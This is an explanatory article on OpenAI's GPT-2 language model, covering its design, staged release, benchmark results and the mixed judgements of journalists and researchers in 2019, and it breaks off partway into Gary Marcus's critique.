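# GPT-2 at release and in hindsight: how judgements of a language model change

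## What GPT-2 was, how it was released and how it scored

GPT-2 (Generative Pre-trained Transformer 2) is a language model that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, announced on 14 February 2019. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. When someone types an opening, GPT-2 continues it in a matching style. OpenAI built GPT-2 as a larger version of its 2018 model, GPT. The company at first held back the larger sizes of GPT-2 out of concern about misuse, and released the last of them on 5 November 2019. GPT-3 followed in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, and people in the field now widely treat GPT-2 as a milestone.

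It is partly true, as a common account holds, that GPT-2's first readers judged it poor and that its importance became clear only later. How far this is true depends on what the program did in 2019, who could run it then, and what OpenAI had measured. Most of the evidence comes from two documents that OpenAI published together. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes the design and test results for specialists, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presents the model to general readers.

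### Predicting the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, introduce the idea with an unfinished sentence about the water of Walden Pond, which is "so beautifully ...". A reader might expect blue, green or clear, and would hardly expect refrigerator. A language model puts numbers on expectations of this kind. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next item: perhaps 30% to blue, 20% to clear, and next to nothing to refrigerator. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its items, each taken in the light of what came before:

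p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

To write, the program draws a token, which is a word or piece of a word, according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling. For most of their printed samples, Radford and colleagues restricted the draw to the 40 most likely tokens at each step. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can take at most 1,024 tokens of text into account at once.

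A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers in the calculation that produces the probabilities. Training repeatedly makes small changes to them so that the token that actually came next in the training text gets a higher probability. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. In the smallest GPT-2, a separate list of 768 numbers represents each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and these lists alone contain about 38.6 million parameters. *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, a web page that adds up the model part by part, gives a total of 124,439,808.

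Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. It is based on the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually occur. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, defines it as the Nth root of the inverse probability of a test text of N words, and describes it as the average number of possible next words, weighted by probability. For example, if a model gave the words of a three-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A model that predicted every word correctly with complete certainty would score 1. Perplexities can be compared only on the same text, because some texts are harder to predict than others.

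In 2019 the usual way to get a program to answer questions or translate was to collect thousands of worked examples of the task and train on them. In zero-shot testing, the tester gives a finished model only a prompt, meaning a text to continue, with no worked examples and no training on the task. To get a summary out of GPT-2, Radford and colleagues pasted in a news article and added "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which people on the internet put before a short version of a text. They then took the first three sentences of the continuation as the summary.

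Radford and colleagues thought this could work because the web contains many examples of tasks that people have already carried out. For example, people quote a French sentence and then give its meaning in English. A program that predicts such passages well has to get the translation right, even if nobody has told it to translate. In principle, a model that predicted all text as well as possible would also predict answers as well as possible, since a question followed by its answer is text too. Whether this works in practice depends on how close training gets to that ideal. Radford and colleagues described their hope that a large enough model would begin to pick up tasks this way as speculation, and they used the tests to check it.

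### The training text and the four sizes

Most earlier researchers had trained language models on one kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. Radford and colleagues wanted as many kinds as possible, because they expected more varied text to contain examples of more tasks. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, was an obvious source, but much of the text they found in it was unintelligible. Instead, they relied on Reddit, a discussion site where members vote on one another's posts, to filter web pages. They collected pages linked from posts whose score, called karma, was at least 3. They took this score as a sign that somebody had found the page interesting, educational or just funny.

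The team collected 45 million links. After extracting the text, removing duplicates and cleaning up, they had slightly over 8 million documents totalling 40 gigabytes, with no links from after December 2017. They called the collection WebText. They removed every Wikipedia page because many tests draw on Wikipedia, and overlap between the training and test text would have made the results harder to interpret. They also filtered out non-English pages, but a language detector still found about 10 megabytes of French in what was left.

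They trained four models on this text. All four are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. The models differ in the number of layers of calculation and in how many numbers represent each token at each layer.

| Label in the paper | Corrected label | Layers | Numbers per token | Research partners could use it from | Anyone could use it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 124M | 12 | 768 | – | 14 February 2019 |
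| 345M | 355M | 24 | 1,024 | – | May 2019 |
| 762M | 774M | 36 | 1,280 | May 2019 | 20 August 2019 |
| 1542M | 1558M, or "1.5B" | 48 | 1,600 | May 2019 | 5 November 2019 |

The double labels (M for million, B for billion) have caused a good deal of confusion. They exist because OpenAI miscounted the parameters. In August 2019 it wrote in the notes to its published code that its original counts "were wrong due to an error". The models never changed, so 117M and 124M refer to the same model. The round figure of 1.5 billion remained in use after the correction, although 1,558 million would round to 1.6 billion.

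Radford and colleagues used "GPT-2" only for the largest of the four models. Within months everyone, including OpenAI, was using the name for the whole family, so a remark from 2019 about "GPT-2" may refer to a model with less than a tenth of the largest one's parameters.

The largest GPT-2 model was big for its time but not outlandish. The smallest was the same size as the original GPT, and the 345M model was the same size as the largest BERT, a 2018 Google model that many of the best systems of the day were built on. The Hugging Face team reports in *Add model card*, a description of the 1.5B version on the company's model-sharing site, that training took one week (168 hours) on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. Radford and colleagues found that, at all four sizes, predictions on held-back WebText pages still improved with more training time.

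### Nine months of releases

In February 2019 OpenAI released the 117M model with code for sampling from it. It kept back the three larger models, the training code and WebText, citing the danger of people using such a model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. A few news organisations got limited access to the full model through an interface. Everybody else had the smallest model and samples that OpenAI had picked by hand.

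The later steps followed a plan OpenAI called staged release, which meant publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects in between. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of the plan. In May the company released the 345M model and began sharing the two larger ones with outside partners. It also published a portion of WebText and roughly 250,000 samples for each of the four models at each sampling setting. The public could then read many samples from the largest model but still could not prompt it.

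When the 774M model came out in August, OpenAI named four partners. Cornell University was studying how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how extremists might use the model. A group at the University of Oregon was working on bias, and one at the University of Texas at Austin on telling the model's text from human text. According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary of the terms, partners could use the model only for internal research, could not pass it on or make money from it, and had to report every four weeks. They also had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

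OpenAI released the largest model on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019). The company acknowledged that other groups had already released larger models, but it completed the staged release anyway, partly to give the field a full example to look back on.

### What the tests measured

The table below gives the test results Radford and colleagues reported, with the smallest model's score beside the largest's where they reported both. Most of the human scores come from OpenAI's announcement. A dash means that neither the paper nor the announcement has a figure.

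| Test and measure | 117M | 1542M | Best earlier system | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: last word guessed right | 45.99% | 63.24% | 59.23% | over 95% |
| LAMBADA: perplexity (lower is better) | 35.13 | 8.63 | 99.8 | about 1–2 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns: right choice among ten | 87.65% | 93.30% | 85.7% | 96% |
| Children's Book Test, names: right choice among ten | 83.4% | 89.05% | 82.3% | 92% |
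| WikiText-2: perplexity | 29.41 | 18.34 | 39.14 | – |
| Penn Treebank: perplexity | 65.85 | 35.76 | 46.54 | – |
| WikiText-103: perplexity | 37.50 | 17.48 | 18.3 | – |
| enwik8: bits per byte (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.93 | 0.99 | – |
| text8: bits per character (lower is better) | 1.17 | 0.98 | 1.08 | – |
| One Billion Word: perplexity | 75.20 | 42.16 | 21.8 | – |
| Winograd schemas: ambiguity resolved correctly | – | 70.70% | 63.7% | over 92% |
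| CoQA, questions about a passage: F1, word overlap with human answers | – | 55 | close to 89 | about 89 |
| News summaries: ROUGE, overlap with a human summary | – | 21.40 | 32.75 | – |
| English to French: BLEU, overlap with a human translation | – | 5 | – | – |
| French to English: BLEU | – | 11.5 | 33.5 | – |
| Natural Questions: answers that match exactly | 1.0% or less | 4.1% | 30–50% | 17 of 100 (one person) |

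The first ten rows cover eight datasets, all of which test prediction, the task GPT-2 was trained on. The largest model beat the best earlier result on seven of the eight without training on those datasets, though the earlier systems typically had. The text8 score is in bits per character, which is another way of expressing perplexity. One bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss, so a score of 0.98 means the model's uncertainty about each character was, on average, slightly less than that of a coin toss.

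LAMBADA is the most telling of the eight. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) took passages from unpublished novels and removed the last word. In one passage, a woman asks a man to photograph her and a friend, and explains that he only has to click the shutter. In the final sentence he nods, throws his cigarette away and takes the missing item, the "camera". A passage was kept only if two people in a row guessed the word from the whole passage and further people who saw only the final sentence failed. About one passage in 25 met this rule. None of the standard language models they tried got even 1% right, and they offered the test as one that a program could not pass using local patterns alone.

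GPT-2's 63% is therefore a large step, though somewhat smaller than it looks, because the figure includes a filter against words that are unlikely to end a sentence. Without the filter, the model got 52.66%. The 95% for people overstates how well people do, since a passage entered the test only if two people had already solved it.

Some of the other records reflect the limits of the rivals as much as the strength of GPT-2. Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 include only one or two million tokens of training text, so earlier systems had learned from very little, while GPT-2 had trained on 40 gigabytes. GPT-2 set the WikiText-103 record by only 0.8 of a point, and undoing the odd formatting of such test files improved its scores by 2.5 to 5 points. This adjustment was arguably fair, because rivals that trained on the same files had learned the formatting. GPT-2 lost badly on One Billion Word, a much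 larger dataset. Radford and colleagues attributed this partly to the dataset's amount of training text and partly to the shuffling of its sentences, which removes long-range structure.

GPT-2 was trained on 8 million web pages, which may have included text from the test sets. Radford and colleagues searched this training data, WebText, for eight-word runs that also occur in the test sets. On average they found 3.2% of the runs, less than the 5.9% that the test sets shared with their own official training sets. Dropping every overlapping LAMBADA item lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. They concluded that overlap gave a small but consistent benefit, which seems right on these numbers, but it cannot explain GPT-2's record scores.

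The Winograd schemas are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", readers immediately know that "it" means the trophy because they are familiar with trophies and suitcases. Each pronoun has two possible referents, so random guessing would score about 50%. GPT-2 scored 70.7%, which beat the previous record by seven points, but the test has only 273 items, so the improvement amounts to about 19 sentences.

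CoQA is the first of the tests to involve work that somebody might want done. The program reads a passage and answers a series of questions about it, some of which, like "Why?", make sense only in light of earlier ones. Answers are scored by F1, which is higher when an answer contains the words of a human answer and lower when it contains others. If the human wrote "white dog" and the program wrote "big white dog", two of the program's three words are right and none of the human's are missing, so the F1 is 80 out of 100.

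GPT-2's score of 55 can look strong or weak depending on what it is compared with. Radford and colleagues noted that it matched or beat three of four baseline systems, all of which had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers that GPT-2 never saw. *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), which introduced the dataset, reports scores of 27.5, 45.4 and 54.7 for those three systems and 66.2 for the fourth. It also lists a fifth system, at 67.2. GPT-2's near-tie with the system at 54.7 is less impressive because that system copied phrases from the passage, so it had almost no way to answer yes or no, which is the right answer to about a quarter of the questions. People scored 89.8 on the same questions. *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering* (2019) describes a combination of models trained for the task that had passed the human score by September 2019, reaching 90.7 on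 the final test set, where people scored 88.8.

Scoring by word overlap counted unfairly against GPT-2 in at least one example that Radford and colleagues printed. The passage describes an Olympic torch relay that went up Mount Everest, and the question is whether the relay climbed any mountains. GPT-2 answered "Everest", while three people had answered "yes" and one "unknown". GPT-2's answer scores zero because it shares no words with theirs, though most readers would accept it. Its answers were generally less encouraging, however. Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often used crude rules, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage.

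GPT-2's summaries were poor. It scored 21.40 on ROUGE, an average over shared words, shared word pairs and longer shared sequences. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98, and the first three scored 31.55. GPT-2's output read like a summary, but it confused details such as the number of cars in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. Removing the prompt "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") lowered its score by 6.4 points, so the prompt had moved the model towards summarising, a task that nobody had trained it for.

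GPT-2 translated better into English than into French because it could draw on its command of English. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one, on a scale to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 into French, slightly worse than replacing each word from a dictionary. It scored 11.5 into English, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without translated sentence pairs. In one test sentence, a man says that a free hernia operation will let him work again. GPT-2's English version, "the operation gratuity he had been promised would not allow him to travel", is grammatical but loses the meaning. The result still surprised Radford and colleagues, who had tried to keep French out of the training text and had left in only about a five-hundredth of what comparable systems used.

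Natural Questions consists of queries that people had typed into Google. GPT-2 had to answer from its parameters alone, and only an exact match with a reference answer counted. It scored 4.1%, far below the 30% to 50% scored by systems that could search for a relevant text and extract the answer from it. For comparison, Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, took the test under the same conditions and scored 17 out of 100. A footnote gives a stricter count of 14, which excludes three answers he felt he should have got right.

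The probability the model assigned to an answer also helped indicate whether it was correct. On the 1% of questions where it was most confident, it was right 63.1% of the time. Of its 30 most confident answers, 22 were correct. It named Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species* with 83.4% probability, but it also wrongly named California as the largest American state by land area, with 59.2% probability.

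For the last two tasks, translation and Natural Questions, the prompts contained several example pairs to show the model the format. Radford and colleagues called the results zero-shot because no parameter changed. The standard term for a test with worked examples in the prompt is now few-shot, so these scores are not directly comparable with later zero-shot results.

The table does not measure the ability to write coherent paragraphs, which OpenAI put first in its announcement. Readers had to judge that from samples. The best known begins with a human-written opening about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which GPT-2 continues as a news report with a named biologist and quotations. Radford and colleagues stated in the caption that this continuation was the best of ten attempts. In it, GPT-2 describes the animals as four-horned just after naming them for their distinctive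 horn. OpenAI estimated that about half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and said the model could do badly on technical or obscure ones. It also listed failures, such as writing about fires that burn under water.

The paper's appendix is a better guide to GPT-2's typical output than the showpieces, because it prints unselected continuations by the smallest and largest models side by side. When continuing an article about Muslim Spain, both models make things up, but the larger one keeps to the subject far better. The 117M model names a King Alfred II of Sweden as an imperial successor. The 1542M model stays with the Reconquista, the Christian conquest of the peninsula, and reads like an encyclopedia, but it credits a "Ferdinand IX" with a victory at Poitiers in 1189 that never took place.

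### Low scores that rose with size

The table starts with record results in prediction and ends with weak results on practical tasks. Scores improve from the 117M model to the 1542M model in every row that has both figures. Radford and colleagues reported both patterns, and gave the improvement with size at least as much weight. They had spaced the four model sizes roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale to study this improvement, and they wrote in the abstract that greater capacity improved performance "in a log-linear fashion across tasks". This means that each multiplication of the parameter count by the same factor should add about the same amount to the score.

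In nine of the ten prediction rows, the published score improves with each of the three increases in model size. In the tenth, common nouns in the Children's Book Test, it drops slightly at the last step, from 93.45% for the 762M model to 93.30% for the largest. Larger models also set more records. The smallest beat the previous best in four of the ten rows, but only the largest did so on WikiText-103. Still, "log-linear" is a generous description of the trend. Accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 46.0% to 55.5%, then 60.1%, then 63.2%. The increases in size also became smaller, from about threefold to about twofold, but that does not fully explain the shrinking gains. Radford and colleagues called the trend noisy across tasks, and four model sizes are few for fitting a line, let alone extending it to sizes nobody had yet trained.

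On the hardest tasks, question answering and translation, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* found that language models beat trivial methods only once they were large enough. The smallest model did no better on Natural Questions than a program that gives every "who" question one stock answer and every "where" question another. The largest answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest, for a score of 4.1%. The paper took this as evidence that small size had been a major reason why neural networks without access to a reference text did so badly at such questions. Readers need both figures to see that size improved the results and that the largest model was still wrong about 96% of the time.

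Radford and colleagues wrote that the results were suggestive as research, but that GPT-2's zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" for practical purposes and that there were undoubtedly many tasks on which it did no better than chance. In later guidance, which the Hugging Face team reproduces, OpenAI told users that it did not support any use that requires the generated text to be true.

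The harshest short judgement of GPT-2's usefulness in February 2019 may well be the one OpenAI itself published, which concerned zero-shot use. OpenAI added that it did not know how much fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, would raise the scores. Few outsiders could find out, because until May the public could run or fine-tune only the 117M model, which had done no better than stock answers on Natural Questions.

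## What journalists and researchers said in 2019

At first only a few reporters could try a version of GPT-2 that OpenAI was withholding, and this restriction shaped what people said about its writing. People also judged different things: whether the sentences read well, whether a whole page was coherent, whether the program was useful, or whether there was anything new in how it worked. Several people said yes to one of these questions and no to another, so a short quotation can easily make someone seem more admiring or more sceptical than they were.

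### Fluent sentences, wandering pages

On the first day, reporters with access noticed that GPT-2 wrote fluently but often incoherently. Vincent (2019) wrote in *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders*, a report for The Verge, that its grammar and spelling were generally correct, but that its text was "usually easily identifiable as non-human" because it strayed off topic and lacked overall coherence. MIT Technology Review (2019) tried the tool for *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* and a lot of the time got "superficially coherent gibberish" or passages that looked copied from news sites, but also found it "often remarkably good at producing realistic text".

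Vox thought GPT-2's prose was rough and its articles became less coherent as they got longer. The Register expected a human reader to notice before long that something was wrong. The Guardian's story was mainly about OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, but it introduced the model as a "revolutionary AI system" in its opening, as quoted in Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release*.

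The outputs printed in VentureBeat's *OpenAI let us generate text with an AI model* show what the reporters meant. Given the sentence "John woke up this morning feeling very hungry", GPT-2 wrote that this was partly because a business had closed for the Thanksgiving break. It then described a meal of salad and nicely browned potatoes. Each sentence is grammatical and the last few could pass for part of a restaurant review, but the text never mentions John again. Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, two of the model's makers, told VentureBeat that it sometimes fudged numbers or switched topics nonsensically.

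The longest trial by a journalist appeared in October in *The Next Word*, an article in The New Yorker by Seabrook (2019). Seabrook got OpenAI to fine-tune the full model on the magazine's non-fiction since 2007 and some older classics, and he pasted in the opening of Lillian Ross's 1950 profile of Ernest Hemingway. The model imitated the magazine's cadences, but it put a puddle of red gravy in Hemingway's front yard and a tiny cow beside his dog. In the next passage Hemingway wore three chain-link belts. Each new passage built on the ones before it, and after three or four the text had drifted far from the prompt. Asking for shorter passages kept the text on topic a little longer before it turned into gibberish. Fine-tuning had given GPT-2 the magazine's style but not the ability to develop a story, and Seabrook judged that a long, structured narrative was completely beyond it for now.

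### What a skimming reader misses

On first reading, Seabrook overlooked the gravy and the cow. He had never seen a machine write so fluently, and he assumed that anyone who could write this well would know how big cows are.

In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, an essay from soon after GPT-2's announcement, Sarah Constantin wrote that OpenAI's samples all looked normal when she skimmed them, but that she noticed mistakes when she concentrated. On a skim, the unicorn story read like a science press release, and a homework essay on the American Civil War read like the work of a C student. But the scientist in the unicorn story names the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, although Ovid was a poet whose name has nothing to do with horns. The story then suggests that unicorns came about when a human met a unicorn, which assumes that unicorns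 already existed. In a *Lord of the Rings* pastiche, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. In a story about reviving John F. Kennedy, doctors take a sample for his brain from his upper chest.

Constantin concluded that GPT-2's text could pass for human writing with readers "on autopilot". She argued that readers take in style and key words without effort, but checking whether one sentence follows from another takes attention, which people use sparingly. She noticed the same habit in herself when the sample about Spanish history interested her and struck her as absurd, while the one about video games bored her and looked fine. A few of her acquaintances found nothing wrong even when she asked them to look for flaws.

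This is weak evidence, since it rests on one person's introspection, a few friends and samples that OpenAI had chosen. Readers also disagreed with her in the comments. One thought GPT-2's text was "obviously internally incoherent" in a way that human writing online rarely is. Still, two other informal trials that year lend her view some support.

The Economist's *How to respond to climate change, if you are an algorithm* describes a test in which six judges of a youth essay competition read an entry by GPT-2 without knowing where it came from. Staff had generated six texts of about 400 words each, joined the larger parts of three and cut one paragraph. Four judges voted no and two voted maybe. They complained that the essay was vague, slow to get to the point and full of rhetorical questions. One judge who voted maybe praised it for backing up its claims with evidence. The only figures in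 the essay are emission targets supposedly set by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and does not set targets.

In *What Happened When The Economist Mag's Essay Contest Got An AI Submission*, a Vox article, Piper (2019) wrote that the judges "were fooled, but they weren't especially impressed". "Fooled" is a little strong, because The Economist had not asked them whether a machine wrote the entry, but none of them raised the possibility in their printed comments. They treated the entry as weak work by a young person, though it is hard to say how weak it was without the votes on the roughly 2,400 human entries.

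Seabrook ran the other trial. He had sent some of the model's prose to the psycholinguist Steven Pinker, who called it "superficially plausible gobbledygook" and explained why. Seabrook had GPT-2 continue part of this reply, then asked people to find where Pinker stopped and GPT-2 began. Almost everyone failed, including OpenAI's research director, Dario Amodei. Only David Ferrucci, who had led the team that built IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, got it right. GPT-2 had added just two sentences, too few for it to wander far, yet they contradict each other. The first rejects the idea that meaning and intent are inseparable, and the second calls their separation an illusion, on the authority of a "learning scientist" whom GPT-2 had made up.

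### Whether it was useful, and whether it was new

Few people in 2019 thought the model was ready for practical work as released. Vincent noted that it did every job worse than a specialised system. Amodei told him the same about translation, but added that "the fact it can do it at all is crazy". Ani Kembhavi, a researcher at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, liked the idea of one system handling many tasks without being trained on them, but said that a score of 56% "doesn't look so good" in the real world.

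People disagreed more about how novel GPT-2 was. Within half an hour of a link to OpenAI's announcement appearing on MetaFilter, a general discussion site, a commenter found it "somewhat depressing that there's no big new idea", only a fairly simple network, a huge dataset and a large budget. Three days later another user quoted a blog post by someone who had trained networks in 2015 to fabricate product reviews. The blogger thought GPT-2 was good work, but "science-as-usual", and that any of dozens of equally strong laboratories could have produced it within a month or two.

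The complaint described the method fairly. OpenAI itself called GPT-2 "a direct scale-up" of its predecessor. People who thought the work important were looking at the results. Jeremy Howard, who had built similar models, told Vincent that OpenAI had shown you could get a program to seem to understand a lot about the world "just by having it read". Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, wrote to MIT Technology Review that such general learning systems "are the future". A person could agree with every fact in the complaint and still consider GPT-2 a discovery, if it was news that enlarging an existing design could achieve this much. In 2019 people could only guess how much more enlarging models would achieve, and even Wu said that progress might level off.

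### How the samples reached readers

The unicorn story did more than any other sample to make GPT-2 famous. The day after the announcement, a blogger reprinted it in Platypus Innovation's *GPT-2* (2019) and found it "very very impressive" despite knowing that it was "cherry-picked". OpenAI had admitted in a footnote to "some meta-cherry-picking", but said it believed the samples were not too unrepresentative. Strange details stand out less in a fantasy, and a MetaFilter user suspected that OpenAI might have picked unicorns because the model's weak grasp of the world made everything it wrote slightly fantastical anyway.

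Picking the best of several attempts can change the impression a great deal. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of being good, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts is good is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The unicorn story took ten attempts. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 succeeded half the time on familiar topics, and at that rate, ten attempts would include at least one good sample 99.9% of the time. A model that succeeded only one time in ten would still produce at least one good sample in 65% of such sets, so readers who see only the best sample cannot tell the two models apart.

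Some press coverage also left out OpenAI's warnings. VentureBeat repeated the figure of one half without saying that it applied only to familiar topics. Another showpiece was an essay arguing that recycling is bad for the world. An OpenAI vice-president thought it would earn a good score on a college admission test, but Amodei told Vincent that results like that came in only "a small fraction" of attempts. In *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI*, Kahn (2019) printed a sample about stolen nuclear material and wrote that the AI had produced it "with no human guidance". The AI did write the text without guidance, but OpenAI had supplied the sample. Even this sample has errors, including an invented energy secretary who promises "to secure the theft".

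The Economist filtered GPT-2's output more heavily for its "interview" with the program. In the magazine's annual preview, *The World in 2020*, deputy editor Tom Standage asked GPT-2 about the coming year and presented its answers as "unedited". By 26 November the blog post *Can Artificial Intelligence Predict the Future?* (2019) was referring readers to the interview for the AI's answers about 2020.

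Standage described his method in a post dated 9 December, which Brendan Dixon, a software architect, quoted at length in Mind Matters' *Did the Economist Really "Interview" an AI?* (2020). GPT-2 had not given very relevant answers to bare questions. According to Singularity Hub's *This Is What an AI Said When Asked to Predict the Year*, Standage therefore wrote an introductory paragraph and began by asking whether GPT-2 had done an interview before. He generated five responses to each later question, picked the most coherent, interesting or amusing one, and deleted any questions GPT-2 had added. By "unedited" he meant that he had not changed the wording of the answers.

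Dixon called the result dishonest. His outlet exists partly to argue that human minds are exceptional, but he was right that few readers would understand "unedited" in that way. By the formula above, a program that gave a good answer one time in five would look good on about two questions in three. Standage himself wrote that GPT-2 did not understand anything and that as a forecaster it was "no better than a Magic 8-Ball", a toy that answers questions at random.

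People who ran GPT-2 at home in February saw much less polished text. On 26 February, when only the 117M model was public, the blog post *Text Generation with GPT-2, OpenAI's Recently Released Language Model* showed a passage on the planets that included the line "A few suns exist now in Mars". Someone who had read the unicorn story first could reasonably have felt cheated. The small model could do better with more training on the right text. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, fine-tuned it on 117 megabytes of out-of-copyright poetry. In *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* (2019) he described the resulting verse as "high-quality", though he was judging his own project.

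OpenAI posted 500 random samples alongside its code, so readers could judge GPT-2 by more than the samples OpenAI had chosen. A user of the forum Tildes pointed to them in a discussion of the announcement, writing that some were "definitely not nearly as good" as the chosen ones but that they were still extremely impressive. This judgement is more informative than most of the praise from that week because the user had looked at both kinds of sample.

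For *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, published in November, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) tried an online demonstration of the 774M version of GPT-2. She typed in the false claim that vaccines cause autism, and GPT-2 continued with a passage she called "stunningly articulate — and terrifying". The passage ended with links to two real scientific papers that had nothing to do with vaccines or autism. Mitchell had needed several runs to get text that sounded human, and even this passage contradicted itself, first stating that vaccines cause autism and later that they may not. On another run, GPT-2 wrote that boiling water "turns into iced water".

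Mitchell's verdict was just as mixed. In 1995 a colleague had written a program that generated titles for scientific papers by counting which words follow which. She wrote that comparing it with GPT-2 was like comparing a dripping faucet to Niagara Falls. But she also thought that GPT-2 had "no world models whatsoever", and she distrusted its score of 70.7% on the Winograd schemas, a test made of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Researchers at the Allen Institute had since removed items that a program could answer using only which words often occur together, such as "lions" and "predators". Mitchell reported that GPT-2 scored 51% on the new set, about what guessing would give.

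### The verdicts by question

| Who | Date in 2019 | Question | Verdict | What they had seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 14 February | Coherent? | No, strays off topic | Full model, through OpenAI's interface |
| MIT Technology Review | 14 February | Fluent? | Often remarkably, often gibberish | Version withheld from the public |
| Kembhavi | 14 February | Useful? | Specialised systems still better | Not stated |
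| Howard | 14 February | New? | Yes, in what it showed | Not stated |
| Socher | 14 February | New? | A good example of the future direction | Not stated |
| MetaFilter commenter | 14 February | New? | No big idea | OpenAI's announcement |
| Platypus Innovation | 15 February | Fluent? | Very impressive | Full model, chosen samples |
| Constantin | Soon after release | Fluent and coherent? | Fluent to a skimmer, incoherent on careful reading | Full model, chosen samples |
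| Branwen | From February | Fluent, in verse? | High-quality | 117M, fine-tuned |
| Six essay judges | By October | A good essay? | Four no, two maybe | Parts of three outputs, size not stated |
| Seabrook | 14 October | Coherent at length? | No, though a fine mimic | Full model, fine-tuned |
| Mitchell | 18 November | Fluent and coherent? | Lucid, but contradicts itself | 774M |
| Standage | 9 December | Useful for forecasting? | No | Size not stated |

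The negative verdicts in the table are about long passages and practical use; hardly anyone thought GPT-2 wrote bad sentences. People with the full model made these criticisms as well as people without it. Better access would therefore not have won over the sceptics, although they would not have seen the small model's worst output.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each person compared GPT-2 with. The essay judges compared it with human entrants. Piper called the same essay "mediocre" but also "a stunning change from what AI was capable of just a few years ago", because she was comparing it with earlier chatbots.

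These comments don't show what the field as a whole thought, because reporters chose whom to call, and the bloggers and forum users were people who had something to say. On MetaFilter, five users marked the complaint about the missing big idea as a favourite, and sixteen marked a reply from a linguist who found it "refreshing", because large, uninterpretable networks no longer looked likely to solve the scientific problems of linguistics. Those counts come from one thread on one evening. Mitchell did call the response of AI researchers as a whole "divided", but she was writing about OpenAI's decision to hold the model back. OpenAI also planned to discuss that decision at a workshop in May, during ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Arguments about the release took up much of the attention that the model's abilities might otherwise have had.

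None of these people said that GPT-2 wrote worse than earlier programs, which is the most natural meaning of "judged poor". Nobody outside OpenAI reported measuring how often the full model produced a good page, so the estimate of one half remained the company's own. OpenAI expected fine-tuning to raise the scores on practical tasks, but neither Seabrook nor Branwen tested that, since both had fine-tuned the model for style. Critics who called GPT-2 useless for real work were judging it largely as OpenAI had released it.

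## The charge that GPT-2 understood nothing

Most complaints about GPT-2 in 2019 concerned its rambling text or its usefulness. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded two AI companies, went further in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He argued that GPT-2 did not understand what it was writing about, and that its mistakes were evidence against the whole approach of trying to produce intelligence by training a large network on a lot of text. For years afterwards, people tested each new model on his examples.

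The essay mixes three claims: that GPT-2 fails certain easy questions, that models built the same way will go on failing them, and that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. Someone can accept any of these and reject the others, and the evidence for each is different.

### What Marcus argued

Marcus started from an old dispute about how much of the mind is innate. Nativists, including Marcus, think people are born with a good deal of mental structure, such as a grammar or a basic grasp of objects, space and time. Empiricists, a school he traced to the philosopher John Locke, think nearly all of it comes from experience. GPT-2 was a neural network trained on 40 gigabytes of text, with no built-in grammar or list of facts, so Marcus treated it as a test of Locke's idea. He also used it to test a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had said in 2015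 that programs would gain common sense by representing thoughts as lists of numbers.

He praised several of GPT-2's abilities. Its sentences were almost always grammatical, it kept to the topic and characters it was given, it coped with typos, and it sometimes got facts right, such as the name for an eclipse. Nobody had written rules for any of this. When a prompt mentioned growing up in Athens and stopped at "I speak fluent", GPT-2 added "Greek". It did equally well with Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai.

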